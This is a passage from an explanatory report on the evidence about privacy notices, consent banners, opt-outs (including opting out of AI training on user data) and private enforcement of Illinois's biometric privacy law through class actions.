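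*Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes an experiment in which respondents took what looked like a survey for developing treatments for sexually transmitted diseases, with intimate questions about risky sex. Before answering, they saw either one of six versions of a privacy disclosure or, in the control group, a blank screen. The versions had the same content but differed in how closely they followed the usual advice, such as using clear titles, concrete examples and a readable font. Every version included the alarming information that the researchers would sell respondents' data, give it to insurance companies and not lock it up.

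Simplifying the privacy policy had little or no effect on what respondents understood, expected or were willing to reveal. Respondents were also happy with the policy, including the group that had seen a blank screen. This is strong evidence against relying on better layout and plainer words. It is weaker evidence about notices that force people to stop, because respondents could move past any of the six versions without taking it in.

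Timing can also weaken a notice. *Gone in 15 seconds* (2013), by Alessandro Acquisti, Idris Adjerid and Laura Brandimarte, describes experiments in which people reacted to whether a notice promised more or less protection than an earlier one, even when the actual risk was the same. A small distraction that delayed the decision by as little as 15 seconds could reduce the notice's effect. By comparison, a worker who signs a fingerprint release in the first week may keep scanning for years.

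Brough, Norton, Sciarappa and John found that a privacy notice can make people feel more vulnerable and less willing to buy, according to the American Marketing Association's *The Bulletproof Glass Effect* (2023). They compare the notice to bulletproof glass in a house, which makes a visitor worry about the neighbourhood. A company that knows this has a commercial reason to keep its notice out of sight.

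Other researchers are more hopeful about design. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), a literature review that accompanied experiments for the British government, lists summaries, shorter texts, layered notices and icons as promising. The most informative recent test is in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, by Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026). They asked 293 parents of young children to decide whether their child could use a learning website. Each parent saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy, then answered six questions about it from memory. Parents passed if they answered at least five correctly.

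| Version of the policy | Passed at first attempt | Called the time a burden |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| Key terms highlighted | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Highlighted, with explanatory notes | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Plain text, then timed slides | 41.7% | 31.2% |
| Highlighted, split into timed pages | 30.6% | 24.5% |
| Timed pages with explanatory notes | 14.5% | 43.6% |

The median parent spent 10 seconds on the plain text and 70 seconds on the version with slides. The slides recapped the key terms as questions and answers, and parents had to stay on each one for at least five seconds. Slowing people down seems to have helped more than explaining things to them, but each group had only about 50 parents. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Ma and colleagues report only one reliable gap, between the slides and the timed pages with notes.

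In three of the versions, parents had to pass before they could consent, and those who failed could review the policy and try again. Most improved their scores, but only 18% to 34% passed the second time, depending on the version. Roughly half of the parents in these versions therefore never qualified to consent. Based on these figures, a law requiring proof of understanding would keep many people from using a product they wanted.

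The other three versions let parents consent whatever they had scored, and 107 of the 110 who failed consented. The website had just shown them the correct answers, so they may have known the terms better than their scores suggest. I find it more striking that 31 of the 32 parents who passed also consented. For this fairly harmless product, knowing the terms made almost no difference to the decision.

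Parents were also poor judges of their own understanding. Those in the plain-text group agreed 81.5% of the time with statements that they had fully read the policy and understood it.

### A one-page biometric release

BIPA requires a notice to state three facts, which a company could do in 100 words. Those take less than half a minute to read, so McDonald and Cranor's objection about reading time is weak for a single notice. It would be stronger if every shop, gym and app handed one out.

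Whether people get the text or only a link to it also matters. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an experiment by Steinfeld with a policy of 451 words. Almost 80% of the 64 people who saw a checkbox and a link ticked the box without opening the link. People who had the policy in front of them spent close to a minute on it. That is long enough to pick up the three facts in a BIPA notice, though too short for most people to read every word of the policy. A worker with a paper form is in much the same position as the people who had the policy in front of them.

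Even careful reading may not have the effect lawyers expect. In *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?*, Strahilevitz and Kugler (2016) studied wording at issue in class actions, including Facebook's wording on face recognition. In one experiment, 1,441 American users of social media and email read excerpts from the companies' policies. Some saw older, vague language, and others saw newer language that described the practice explicitly.

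Many participants read closely, yet the two groups gave the same answers about whether agreeing to the policy would allow the practice. They generally thought it would, even when they found the practice intrusive and the wording was vague. Strahilevitz attributes this to lawyers looking at the words of a policy while other people draw on their experience and assume companies are allowed to do such things. The experiment measured beliefs about permission, so the explicit version may still have taught people something about face recognition. But the results give little reason to think that clearer wording alone would lead more people to object.

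How much a notice can tell people also depends on the device. Workers who press a finger against a scanner already know that it reads their fingerprint, but they need a notice to learn what happens to the data. Kathleen deGrasse, the Hyundai buyer, needed a notice to learn that her car had a camera pointed at her.

People can't learn from a consent form what a thief might do with their faceprint in ten years. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) uses an online field experiment to argue that people who say they value privacy but give away their data are choosing under uncertainty about the risk, not being inconsistent. Cofone proposes, among other remedies, a right to revisit old disclosures when new risks appear. BIPA's deletion deadline provides some of the same protection without requiring anyone to predict the risks at sign-up.

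### What chatbot companies tell their users

AI companies' policies raise a different problem, because they omit much of what a reader might want to know. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) analysed 28 documents, mostly as of May 2025, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They concluded that all six companies appeared to train their models on users' conversations by default. For Amazon, they had to rely on a notice inside its Nova chatbot because its written privacy policy didn't mention AI training. Anthropic had trained only on the chats of users who opted in, until it announced a change in August 2025.

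To find all this, the researchers had to start from each company's main policy, follow the links, and then open accounts to see what the companies showed users. For OpenAI alone, they found six documents, four of which were FAQ pages. In nearly every case, the secondary documents described practices that the company had left out of its main policy.

Users could act on some of the details if they found them. Anthropic kept chats for five years if users allowed training and for 30 days if they opted out. Google warned people not to type in anything they wouldn't want a human reviewer to see.

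King and colleagues also checked each company's policies for eight possible sources of training data, such as uploaded images and licensed material. For 22 of the 48 combinations of company and source, they recorded "Not Specified" because the policies didn't mention the source or were ambiguous. A person could read and understand all of such a policy and still not know whether the company used that source. Comprehension experiments can't detect this problem, since researchers write quiz questions that the text answers.

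### Readers other than the customer

The best defence of privacy notices is that officials can use them to hold a company to its own words, whether or not customers read them. McDonald and Cranor describe how the FTC enforced privacy policies that companies had published voluntarily. It even acted against CartManager, a supplier of online shopping carts that had no policy of its own, for renting out customer lists when the shops it worked for had promised not to sell customers' data.

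Researchers and journalists can use policies in the same way, as King and colleagues did. A missing notice can be as useful to plaintiffs as a published one. Apple admitted that it had no published retention policy for its People album, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove it. Vague notices are much less helpful, as the Samsung plaintiffs found when they relied on the company's privacy policy.

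Companies that choose their own wording have good reason to stay vague. Marotta-Wurgler's *Understanding Privacy Policies* found that the average policy met 39% of the FTC's 2012 guidelines. Companies were less likely to include terms that cost them money or restricted what they could do. BIPA is better in this respect because it specifies what a notice must contain.

A second defence is the "informed minority" hypothesis from economics. Sellers usually can't tell which customers read the terms, so they may have to offer everyone decent terms to keep the few who do. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) set out to test this hypothesis in an early version of their study of software shoppers.

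Their numbers make the hypothesis look implausible for software licences. Suppose a company makes $20 on each sale, and two of every 1,000 customers read the licence and leave if they dislike it. A clause they dislike then costs the company $40 in lost profit, which it recovers if the clause earns just over four cents from each of the other 998 customers. Even this example overstates the loss, given Marotta-Wurgler's finding that readers bought the software anyway.

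Some evidence suggests that markets can reward privacy under better conditions. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies* reports that shoppers paid a small premium to buy from more protective sites when they could see privacy ratings while choosing. Marotta-Wurgler found that adult websites, whose customers have obvious reasons to care about privacy, gave the clearest notice of their practices and reported collecting and sharing less data than other sites. But the customers in both examples can easily switch to a competitor, which a worker whose employer has installed a fingerprint clock can rarely do.

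The newest hope is that software could read privacy notices for people. In a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, Obar (2016) called notice and choice "a great place to start, but a terrible place to finish" and suggested that people need the kind of help with privacy policies that they get with their taxes. An earlier attempt, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, let websites publish their policies in a standard code that a browser could check against a user's wishes. Popular browsers supported it, but most users never became familiar with it.

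AI assistants can now read ordinary prose, so they don't need websites to adopt a special code. In 2025, King and colleagues decided against using language models for their analysis because they worried about errors and invented content. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a current one can easily find the purpose and retention period in a short release. An assistant still can't report what a company has left out, and the policies King and colleagues studied left nearly half of their questions about training data unanswered. Several of the companies that wrote those policies also make the assistants people would ask, which creates a conflict of interest.

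## Whether consent and opt-out give people a real choice

Someone can read and understand a notice and still have little say in what happens next. The refuse button may be two screens away, or the company may treat silence as agreement. A worker who refuses may lose the job. A company that gets a person's picture from someone else may never ask that person at all. Better notices don't fix these problems. Researchers have closely measured the effects of layout and defaults, mainly on websites and phones. The evidence about workers and people who were never asked comes mostly from laws and court cases.

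### How the layout of a banner changes the answer

Websites in Europe need consent before they place tracking cookies, small files that let advertisers recognise the same browser on different sites. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) tested how much the form of the request matters by showing different banners to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. One banner listed several types of cookie with a box beside each, and the boxes were empty for some visitors and already ticked for others. The researchers compared the results with three million decisions logged by Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners to other websites.

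| Share who accepted all cookies | Boxes empty | Boxes already ticked |
|---|---|---|
| German shopping site | 0.16% | 83.55% |
| Cookiebot's customers | 5.59% | 98.84% |

The figures for the shopping site cover only people who accepted or declined everything, and most visitors ignored the banner. Of the 1,239 people who answered the version with empty boxes, two accepted everything. The Cookiebot comparison is less controlled because Cookiebot's customers chose their own layouts, but it shows the same pattern across about 2,000 sites.

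When visitors saw plain "Accept" and "Decline" buttons, more of them accepted than declined. Depending on which banner it used, the site's owner could have reported that nearly everyone who answered agreed to the cookies, that most did, or that nobody did. It's hard to say which result is closest to what the visitors wanted. They typically answered within four to eight seconds, and 44 of the 61 people who clicked and later filled in a survey said they clicked because the banner annoyed them.

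European law forbids pre-ticked consent boxes and requires that refusing be as easy as accepting. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) checked the consent banners on 680 popular British websites for three minimum conditions: users consent through a deliberate act, rejecting everything takes no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box is pre-ticked. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. Half had no button for rejecting everything.

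Nouwens and colleagues gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that inserted consent banners into their everyday browsing. Removing "reject all" from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. In 93% of cases, people never went past the first page.

Forty people, most of them students, is a small sample. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), a larger experiment with American internet users, found a weaker effect. Hiding the reject option lowered rejections by 17.8% on sites the researchers sent people to, and by 9.4% on sites people visited on their own. Reordering or recolouring the buttons changed acceptance by less than 4%. Utz and colleagues had found a larger effect when they turned a plain "Accept" link into a highlighted button, so colour may matter more in some designs. But an extra click seems to be a more reliable way to discourage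 refusals.

Compliance has improved since then. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues replayed archived copies of European websites and found that the share complying with the rule on "reject all" buttons rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024 (*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, 2026). *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of 1,058 notices had a direct reject button, while 22% offered only "accept" or "settings". The two studies used different sites and tools, so the difference between their figures doesn't measure recent progress.

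BIPA has no rule to stop a company from presenting the release with a large "I agree" button and no way to decline except to leave.

### Opt-in and opt-out on the iPhone

Until April 2021, iPhone apps could track people across other companies' apps and websites unless users found and turned on a setting called Limit Ad Tracking. Since then, each app has had to ask first. *Explaining App Tracking Transparency* (Rijo, 2026) describes a standard prompt with two buttons, "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track". Apps may not reward people for agreeing or withhold features from those who refuse.

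Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, measured the effect with data on billions of ads. The share of American iPhone and iPad traffic that advertisers could track fell from 73% to 18%. On Android phones, where the rules had not changed, it stayed near 94%. For 31 March 2022, the last day in their data, they broke the figure down (counting each user in proportion to the ads they saw):

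1. Children made up 7% of users, and apps may not track them. That left 93%.
2. Of the adults, 46% had used a setting that blocks all tracking requests. That left 54% of adults.
3. Apps asked 93% of the remaining adults for permission.
4. Of the people they asked, 64% refused and 36% agreed.

Multiplying 0.93 × 0.54 × 0.93 × 0.36 gives about 17%.

These figures imply that about 78% of adults had actively refused, either through the setting or at the prompt, and that only about 4% had never been asked. Inertia, the usual explanation for the gap between opt-in and opt-out, therefore seems to account for little of the refusal under opt-in. Under the old system, 21% had opted out. Publicity around Apple's change may have changed some people's minds, but the old opt-out still seems to have captured only about a quarter of the people who would refuse if asked.

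Apple's wording also made refusal more likely. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed 11,000 American and British adults either the tracking prompt or the one Apple uses for personalised ads in its own apps. The tracking prompt lowered agreement by 12.4 percentage points. According to a post quoted in Tsai's *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (2026), Apple put the refusal button at the top of the prompt for other companies and at the bottom of its own.

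The German competition regulator found that Apple gave its own apps more favourable prompts, according to Reuters' *Apple To Change App Data Consent Rules, German Regulator Says* (2026). Apple agreed to remove "possibly discouraging symbols and wording". It will also let apps ask again after a refusal (Rijo, 2026, *Apple's German ATT deal lets apps re-ask users who already said no*). The regulator's complaint about unequal treatment was fair, but asking people again until they agree can also wear them down.

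### Finding the opt-out in California

California's privacy law lets covered companies sell or share personal information until a consumer opts out, rather than requiring consent first. Consumers have to find out how to opt out. Consumer Reports (2020) had 543 Californians try to do so at 214 data brokers, companies that trade in personal data. On 42.5% of the sites, at least one of three testers couldn't find the opt-out link.

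Some companies didn't offer a way to opt out. *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (2024) found no opt-out link on almost 30% of the sites that the law very likely covered, although 43 of the 148 sites without a link said they didn't sell personal information. Opt-out requests can also fail. *Dark Patterns in the Opt-Out Process* (2024) describes tests of 330 websites, of which 74.2% resolved the request. On 11.2%, the researchers couldn't submit a request, for example because the page was broken or sent them to another tool. On the other 14.5%, they submitted a request but the company didn't fulfil it.

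Few people seem to use the right to opt out. Paramount's *CCPA Metrics 2025* reports 9,456 opt-outs for the whole year, including requests from people outside California, which has about 39 million residents. The count is incomplete, because Paramount had no figures for requests through third-party tools, and many Californians never use its services. But the contrast with the iPhone is so large that a lack of interest in privacy is unlikely to explain the low number.

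A browser signal called Global Privacy Control removes most of the work of opting out. A person switches it on once, and the browser sends an opt-out to every site they visit. *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) explains that businesses covered by California's law must obey the signal but can still share data with their "service providers". A 2025 California law, AB 566, will require browsers to offer such a setting from 2027.

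Farronato and colleagues estimate that making a single cookie choice in the browser would be worth $3.70 a week more to each user than the best banner, even if users understood the banner's default correctly, mostly because it saves time. Some of their other results count against opt-in. With a neutral banner, 61% to 65% of people accepted all cookies, and the best default for people who closed a banner without answering was to accept. However, the participants had agreed to install research software that monitored their browsing, so they may care less about tracking than other people. And 52.2% of them wrongly believed that closing a banner rejected cookies, so many who closed one probably thought they had refused.

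### Opting out of AI training

Like the chatbot companies that King and colleagues studied, social media platforms train AI on users' data by default. In May 2025 Meta began training on public posts by adults in the European Union unless they filed an objection. A court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop the plan. In November 2025 LinkedIn extended AI training to the data of members in Europe unless they turned the setting off.

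When Anthropic stopped using opt-in consent for training on users' chats, it showed users a window with a prominent "Accept" button and, in smaller type, a switch already set to allow the training. The design was much the same as the pre-ticked boxes on the German shopping site. Users could refuse by turning the switch off before they accepted, and they could change the setting later.

None of the three companies seems to have published how many people refused, so outsiders cannot tell how well these opt-outs work. The best measurements of opt-outs are for website owners. European copyright law allows AI developers to mine public web pages unless the rights holder has objected in a machine-readable form. In October 2026, Lawenda checked 3.4 million websites in five countries and found that between 0.70% (Germany) and 3.82% (the Czech Republic) had opted out of AI training (*Who sets the consent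 signal?*, 2026).

It was often unclear from the opt-out rate alone whether site owners or their platform had made the choice. When a website platform set the opt-out by default, 60% to 95% of its sites had it, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on themselves. Platform defaults accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent", meaning that the platform has decided for its customers. Opt-out rates are therefore poor evidence of whether owners object to AI companies using their work.

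Opting out also achieves less than people might expect. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) points out that copies of a work may appear across the internet, that its owner can't opt out of every AI system, and that opting out has no effect on a model already trained on the work. Likewise, a user who finds the setting late can't undo earlier training on their posts. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) collects social media comments, including one from a person who had just discovered that a company had been training on their posts for two years. Another commenter complained that an opt-out form demanded screenshots showing that the AI had their personal information. These comments don't show how common such problems are, but a platform could avoid both by asking users for permission before training on their data.

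### Consent at work

A worker asked to use a fingerprint clock usually knows what the employer wants and can refuse without searching for a button, but may lose the job for refusing. Illinois employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and BIPA lets them make a written release a condition of employment. A person with two job offers may have a real choice, but someone who has already worked in a warehouse for ten years when the employer installs the clock has much less of one.

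European data protection regulators take the stricter view, in their joint guidelines, that a worker's consent is unlikely to be free because the worker depends on the employer and may fear the consequences of refusing. An employer who wants to scan fingerprints therefore usually can't rely on a signed consent form and has to find another legal ground, such as a specific duty in employment law, and show that scanning is necessary.

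Illinois could instead have required employers to offer a badge or a PIN. *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) notes that manufacturers adopted biometric door access in place of key fobs, so the cost of offering an alternative would often be modest. The main objection is that fingerprint clocks are partly meant to stop workers from clocking in for absent colleagues, and workers who wanted to do this would choose a badge. Employers could watch badge users more closely, but that would put workers at a disadvantage for refusing to use the fingerprint clock.

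Unions put some workers in a better position than a consent form does, though most American workers have no union. In Miller v. Southwest Airlines (2019), a case about airline workers' fingerprints, the Seventh Circuit treated how workers clock in as something for unions and employers to bargain over, and reasoned that a union could consent for its members. In return, a union can ask for the option to use a badge or for a shorter retention period, but it can also agree to something that an individual member would have refused.

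Customers face milder pressure. In the survey by Utz and colleagues, 28 of 94 people wrongly expected that declining cookies would keep them out of the website. Sometimes the pressure is real, as when Kathleen deGrasse's car disabled cruise control because she tried to switch off the camera. Whether she still had a free choice depends on what else she could buy. Under Apple's rule against withholding features, people lose nothing by refusing, but BIPA contains no such rule.

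### People whom nobody asks

A consent form, however fair, is useless to people who appear in somebody else's photograph, because they never see it. Clayton Zellmer, for example, had no Facebook account through which he could refuse. People whose pictures Clearview copied from the web had the same problem, as do passers-by in front of a shop's camera.

An opt-out helps such people very little. They first have to learn that a company may have their picture. If its database has faces without reliable names, they then have to send a photograph so the company can search for them, which gives a faceprint to the company they want to avoid. And they have to repeat this for every company that copied the same pictures.

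The problem continues in AI training. Meta has told people that it may use information about them even if they object or have no account, for example if they appear in a picture that another user shared. An objection therefore covers a person's own posts far better than it covers what others share about them. The friend who posted the picture may have carefully considered and agreed to this use, but that agreement also affects the person pictured.

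Consent can still have a limited role here. A face recognition system could scan everyone but keep templates only for people who have enrolled, and delete the other scans immediately. Facebook's tagging worked partly this way, since it had no template to match with Zellmer. The system would still scan strangers without asking them, but it could not identify them. Legislators have to decide whether that is acceptable, since the strangers have no chance to.

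### Solove's argument about scale

Solove argued in 2013 that even if a company showed a perfectly fair form to everyone it affected, people would still have too many such decisions to make. He called the notice-and-consent approach privacy self-management, and argued that a person might manage their dealings with a few companies but not with hundreds. A person may also sensibly give one harmless fact to each of several companies, then find that someone has combined the facts to reveal something the person would never have disclosed. No single company can warn of this in its form, because it knows only the facts it was given.

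In the cookie banner study by Nouwens and colleagues, the typical site that listed its partners named 315 companies. Where the companies were described, reading the descriptions for one site would take about half an hour on average. Few people look at the detail. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites an experiment in which 68% of users ignored or closed the banner, 25.4% accepted everything, 5.3% rejected everything and 0.4% opened the detailed settings.

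A browser signal solves part of the problem because one choice covers thousands of sites. It works less well for faces and voices. A person might accept a scan to unlock a phone but refuse one at a concert, and someone passing a street camera has no way to send it a browser signal. A single setting also doesn't help people foresee how companies will combine their data.

Solove later proposed, in *Murky Consent*, that the law treat most privacy consent as partly fictional rather than as simply valid or invalid. Such consent would give companies only weak, limited permission to use data. Companies would have to ask for consent fairly, respect people's reasonable expectations, act loyally towards them, and avoid unreasonable risks. People could not waive these duties by consenting.

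BIPA already does some of this, since its rules on deletion, security and sale still apply after someone consents. But those rules are fairly specific, while Solove's duties are broad enough that a judge would have to decide what loyalty requires of a company that trains a model on faces. The company might not know the answer until years later. Such judgements seem hard to avoid if people cannot make the decisions themselves, even though notice and consent was supposed to spare the state from making them.

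### Pizza and the privacy paradox

Some economists doubt that people care about privacy as much as they say. Athey, Catalini and Tucker tested this with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who were receiving $100 each in bitcoin. They asked the students for friends' email addresses and offered some students a pizza to share with those friends. The offer made students much more willing to give real addresses, including those who had said they cared about privacy. The researchers called this gap between words and behaviour the digital privacy paradox.

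The experiment is good evidence that stated preferences poorly predict what people will do when offered a small reward. It is weaker evidence that they place little value on privacy. An email address is not very sensitive, and the university setting probably made the request look safe. In Svirsky's Facebook experiment, most people turned down a small payment when they could see the trade-off between money and privacy.

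The students were also trading their friends' data for a pizza, and the friends had no say. So the experiment is at least as clear an example of one person's consent failing to protect someone else as it is of people being indifferent to their own privacy.

Small rewards create a practical problem for a consent law, even if people value their privacy highly. A shop that wants faceprints could offer a free coffee to customers who sign a consent form, and many might sign. If the law allows such offers, the company may pay very little for each signature, whatever harm a leak might later cause. But banning them would stop people from making trades they like.

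### The case for asking

Opt-in can still protect people who never read consent forms, because a company that needs a signature has no right to collect data from anyone who ignores the form. On the German shopping site, nearly everybody who clicked "submit" without thinking was protected when the boxes started empty, but most were exposed when the boxes were already ticked. Legislators can therefore change the outcome by choosing the default, even if they can't make anyone better informed.

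Apple's prompt supports a stronger claim, that people will often refuse tracking when they get a short question at the right moment and lose nothing by saying no. Kraft and colleagues estimate that these refusals cut American publishers' advertising revenue from Apple users by 21%, because advertisers paid 51% more for people they could track. The main argument against such prompts is that apps may charge more or offer less if they earn less from advertising. The prompt didn't end tracking. Kraft and colleagues cite research showing that many apps could still collect enough information about a device to recognise it, although Apple forbids this.

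The iPhone results do not easily apply to BIPA. Apple writes the consent question for other companies' apps, blocks the advertising identifier when someone refuses, and forbids apps from punishing users who refuse. Under BIPA, the company that wants the faceprint writes its own consent form, runs the scanner, and can usually turn away anyone who won't sign.

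## How private lawsuits enforce the law, and against whom

Apple can remove an app from its store for ignoring a user's refusal, but BIPA assigns no official to inspect fingerprint clocks or consent forms. A company that skips the form therefore usually faces no consequence until a worker or customer sues.

### From complaint to settlement

A typical case has five stages.

1. One or two people file a complaint on behalf of everyone in the same position, usually in an Illinois state court. They have five years to sue. Business groups had argued for one year, but the Illinois Supreme Court rejected that limit, according to Meisel (2023), in *Court rulings supercharge Illinois’ strongest-in-nation biometric privacy law*.

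2. The company often moves the case to federal court, a step called removal. A federal law allows this if the class has at least 100 members, more than $5 million is at stake, and at least one member comes from a different state than a defendant. BIPA cases reach that sum easily. At $5,000 a person, 1,001 people are enough.

3. The company asks the judge to dismiss the case. At this stage, the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true and asks only whether they would amount to a violation. Samsung won this way. An eyewear company did too, until the Seventh Circuit ruled that the dismissal had come too early, as Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool* reports.

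4. If the case survives, both sides gather evidence and the plaintiffs ask for class certification. A company that faced claims from two people may then face claims from 100,000.

5. The company settles or goes to trial. Trials are rare, and the first one, against the railway company BNSF, took place only in October 2022. A judge has to approve a class settlement, and approval can fail. The Seventh Circuit threw out Clearview's settlement because a representative of the nationwide class should have signalled agreement to its "meager" benefits, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

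Harger (2023) examined 121 consumer cases in *Who Benefits from BIPA?* and found that about 57% ended in dismissal. Some of those plaintiffs had weak claims and others probably settled privately, but court records usually don't show which happened.

### Rosenbach and the meaning of "aggrieved"

For a decade, few people used the law. Section 20 lets "any person aggrieved" sue, but the legislators hadn't defined "aggrieved." When Stacy Rosenbach sued over the scan of her son's thumb, Six Flags argued that he wasn't aggrieved because nobody had stolen or misused the print, so he had suffered no actual harm. An intermediate appeals court agreed.

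In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that "an individual need not allege some actual injury or adverse effect" beyond the violation of their rights under the Act. The justices noted that legislators explicitly require actual damage in other Illinois laws when they want to. They also thought that making people wait for harm before suing would defeat the purpose of the law, since nobody can replace a stolen fingerprint. The threat of damages is supposed to make companies "prevent problems before they occur", in the words of a later ruling that Meisel quotes.

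The Rosenbach decision made cases much easier to bring. A plaintiff no longer had to trace a leak or prove a loss, and could rely on a missing form, which the company could hardly dispute. Fensom and colleagues counted 12 BIPA cases filed in federal court in 2018 and 173 in 2020. Rosenbach probably caused much of this rise, but not all of it. According to Meisel, the rush had already begun around 2017 and 2018, as Chicago lawyers started to specialise in the law and more companies bought scanners.

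### The argument over injury in federal court

Rosenbach decided who can sue in state court. In federal court, a plaintiff must also have standing under the US Constitution, which requires a concrete injury. A violation of a statute doesn't automatically count as one.

The side that wants to be in federal court has to show that the plaintiff has standing, which requires an injury. In BIPA cases that side is usually the company, because it removed the case from state court. So a company that denies harming anyone may have to argue that the plaintiff was injured, while the plaintiff's lawyers argue that she wasn't.

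Three Seventh Circuit rulings set out which claims can stay:

- In Bryant v. Compass Group (2020), a worker had to register her fingerprint to buy food from vending machines in a workplace cafeteria. The judges held that the company injured her by taking the print without the required information, because she lost the chance to make an informed choice. They compared this to a trespass. But they found no such injury in the company's failure to publish a retention schedule.
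- In Fox v. Dakkota Integrated Systems (2020), a former factory worker said that her employer had kept her hand scan after she left. The judges held that unlawfully keeping a person's data is a concrete injury, even though it violates the same subsection as the missing schedule in Bryant.
- In Thornley v. Clearview AI (2021), the plaintiffs sued only under the ban on profiting from biometric data, and only for people with no injury beyond the violation itself. The judges sent the case back to state court. They recognised that the plaintiffs had worded their complaint to stay out of federal court, and said that plaintiffs are generally free to do this.

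A case that a federal judge sends back continues in state court, where Rosenbach applies. A single complaint can end up in two courts, with the claim about the missing release in one and the claim about the missing schedule in the other.

The results don't match most people's sense of what is serious. Federal judges accept that a missing consent form is a real injury, but they may not count a company's sale of billions of faceprints as one if the complaint is worded narrowly. Bryant is still an important ruling for a law built on consent, because the judges treated the chance to decide as valuable in itself, whether or not the worker would have refused.

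### Two counts of the dockets

Nobody has a complete list of BIPA lawsuits. The two largest published counts used different databases and got different results.

| | Fensom and colleagues (2025) | Harger (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' employer | Analysis Group, an economic consulting firm | Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group |
| Database | Lex Machina | Westlaw Edge |
| Courts | Federal | Federal and state |
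| Period | January 2015 to September 2024 | Up to November 2022 |
| Size | 909 cases | 296 federal and 381 state filings |
| Workplace share | 58% brought by workers | 88% about timekeeping |

Fensom and colleagues had a team of reviewers record the type of biometric data, industry and type of plaintiff in each case. Fingerprints appeared in 52% of the cases, faces in 40%, hands in 11%, voices in 7% and irises in 1%, with some cases involving more than one. Workers sued mostly over fingerprints (83% of their cases), and consumers mostly over faces (84%).

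The difference in courts explains part of the gap between 58% and 88%. An Illinois employer generally can't remove a case to federal court if it was brought only for Illinois workers. Harger found that most timekeeping cases stayed in state court, and Fensom and colleagues didn't look at state court cases.

But Harger's own numbers suggest other causes. She found that 52% of her consumer cases, or about 63, were in federal court, where they made up 21% of filings. Fensom and colleagues found a consumer share of 42%. Their count covers almost two more years, and Harger removed duplicates from the consumer cases but not from the total.

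The 88% also conflicts with the rest of her study. Her 121 consumer cases make up 18% of the 677 filings, so timekeeping cases can't make up more than 82%. Her employer, the Chamber of Progress, had an interest in a high number, since she uses it to warn other states against copying the law. Bloomberg Law's *Most Illinois Biometric Privacy Suits Hit Employers, Study Finds* (2023) describes the Chamber as a "big tech industry group". Analysis Group has a less obvious interest in the answer, although its economists work for companies in litigation. Fensom and colleagues mention no outside funding.

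Harger's database also missed many cases. It included nine filings from 2018 across state and federal courts, fewer than the 12 that Fensom and colleagues found in federal court alone. Meisel reports that people filed more than 2,000 suits between about 2018 and March 2023, roughly three times Harger's total. The missing cases are probably mostly from state courts, and therefore mostly about workers. In a complete count, the workers' share might even be close to 88%, but it is safer to conclude that workers brought a clear majority of the suits.

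### Why judges certify these classes

Amazon's virtual try-on tool shows shoppers how lipstick or glasses would look on their own faces. Tanya Svoboda used it to try on lipstick in 2020. She sued Amazon in state court in September 2021, and Amazon moved the case to federal court. On 30 March 2024, a federal judge certified a class of everyone who had used the tool in Illinois since September 2016, according to Maatman and Zmick's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class*. The Seventh Circuit upheld the class in *Svoboda v. Amazon* in December 2025. By then, more than four years after Svoboda sued, no judge or jury had decided whether Amazon broke the law.

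To certify a class like this one, a judge must find that the questions its members share outweigh the individual ones. In Svoboda, the main questions were whether the software used biometric identifiers, whether Amazon collected them, and whether it published a policy, gave notice and obtained releases. Each question has the same answer for all 100,000 or more users.

Amazon's best objection concerned location, since the law applies only to people who used the tool in Illinois. The plaintiffs proposed to use billing addresses, IP addresses and sworn statements to prove location. On the lowest estimate from Amazon's supplier, IP addresses place a phone in the right city, within 100 kilometres, only 54% of the time. The judges thought the combined evidence was good enough, and that Amazon could challenge individual claims later.

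Amazon also argued that some shoppers fully understood the tool and used it anyway. The judges did not doubt this, but replied that every shopper had clicked the same "try on" button. They left open whether consent is a defence at all. If it is, it succeeds or fails for all the shoppers together.

BIPA is well suited to class actions because a company's liability depends on what it did, such as whether it showed customers the notice, rather than on what they understood. If the law required customers to understand the notice, a judge might have to examine what each of 100,000 people knew, and few plaintiffs could get a class certified. Such a law would come closer to informed consent, but private lawsuits could hardly enforce it.

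The judge must also find that a class action is better than separate lawsuits. Amazon objected that the possible damages were so large, but the Seventh Circuit answered that a judge can reduce an excessive award. The plaintiffs had already spent over $100,000 on experts to analyse the software, more than 20 times the most that one person can recover in fixed damages for a single violation. A person who sued alone could recover those costs only by winning, and hardly anyone had sued alone.

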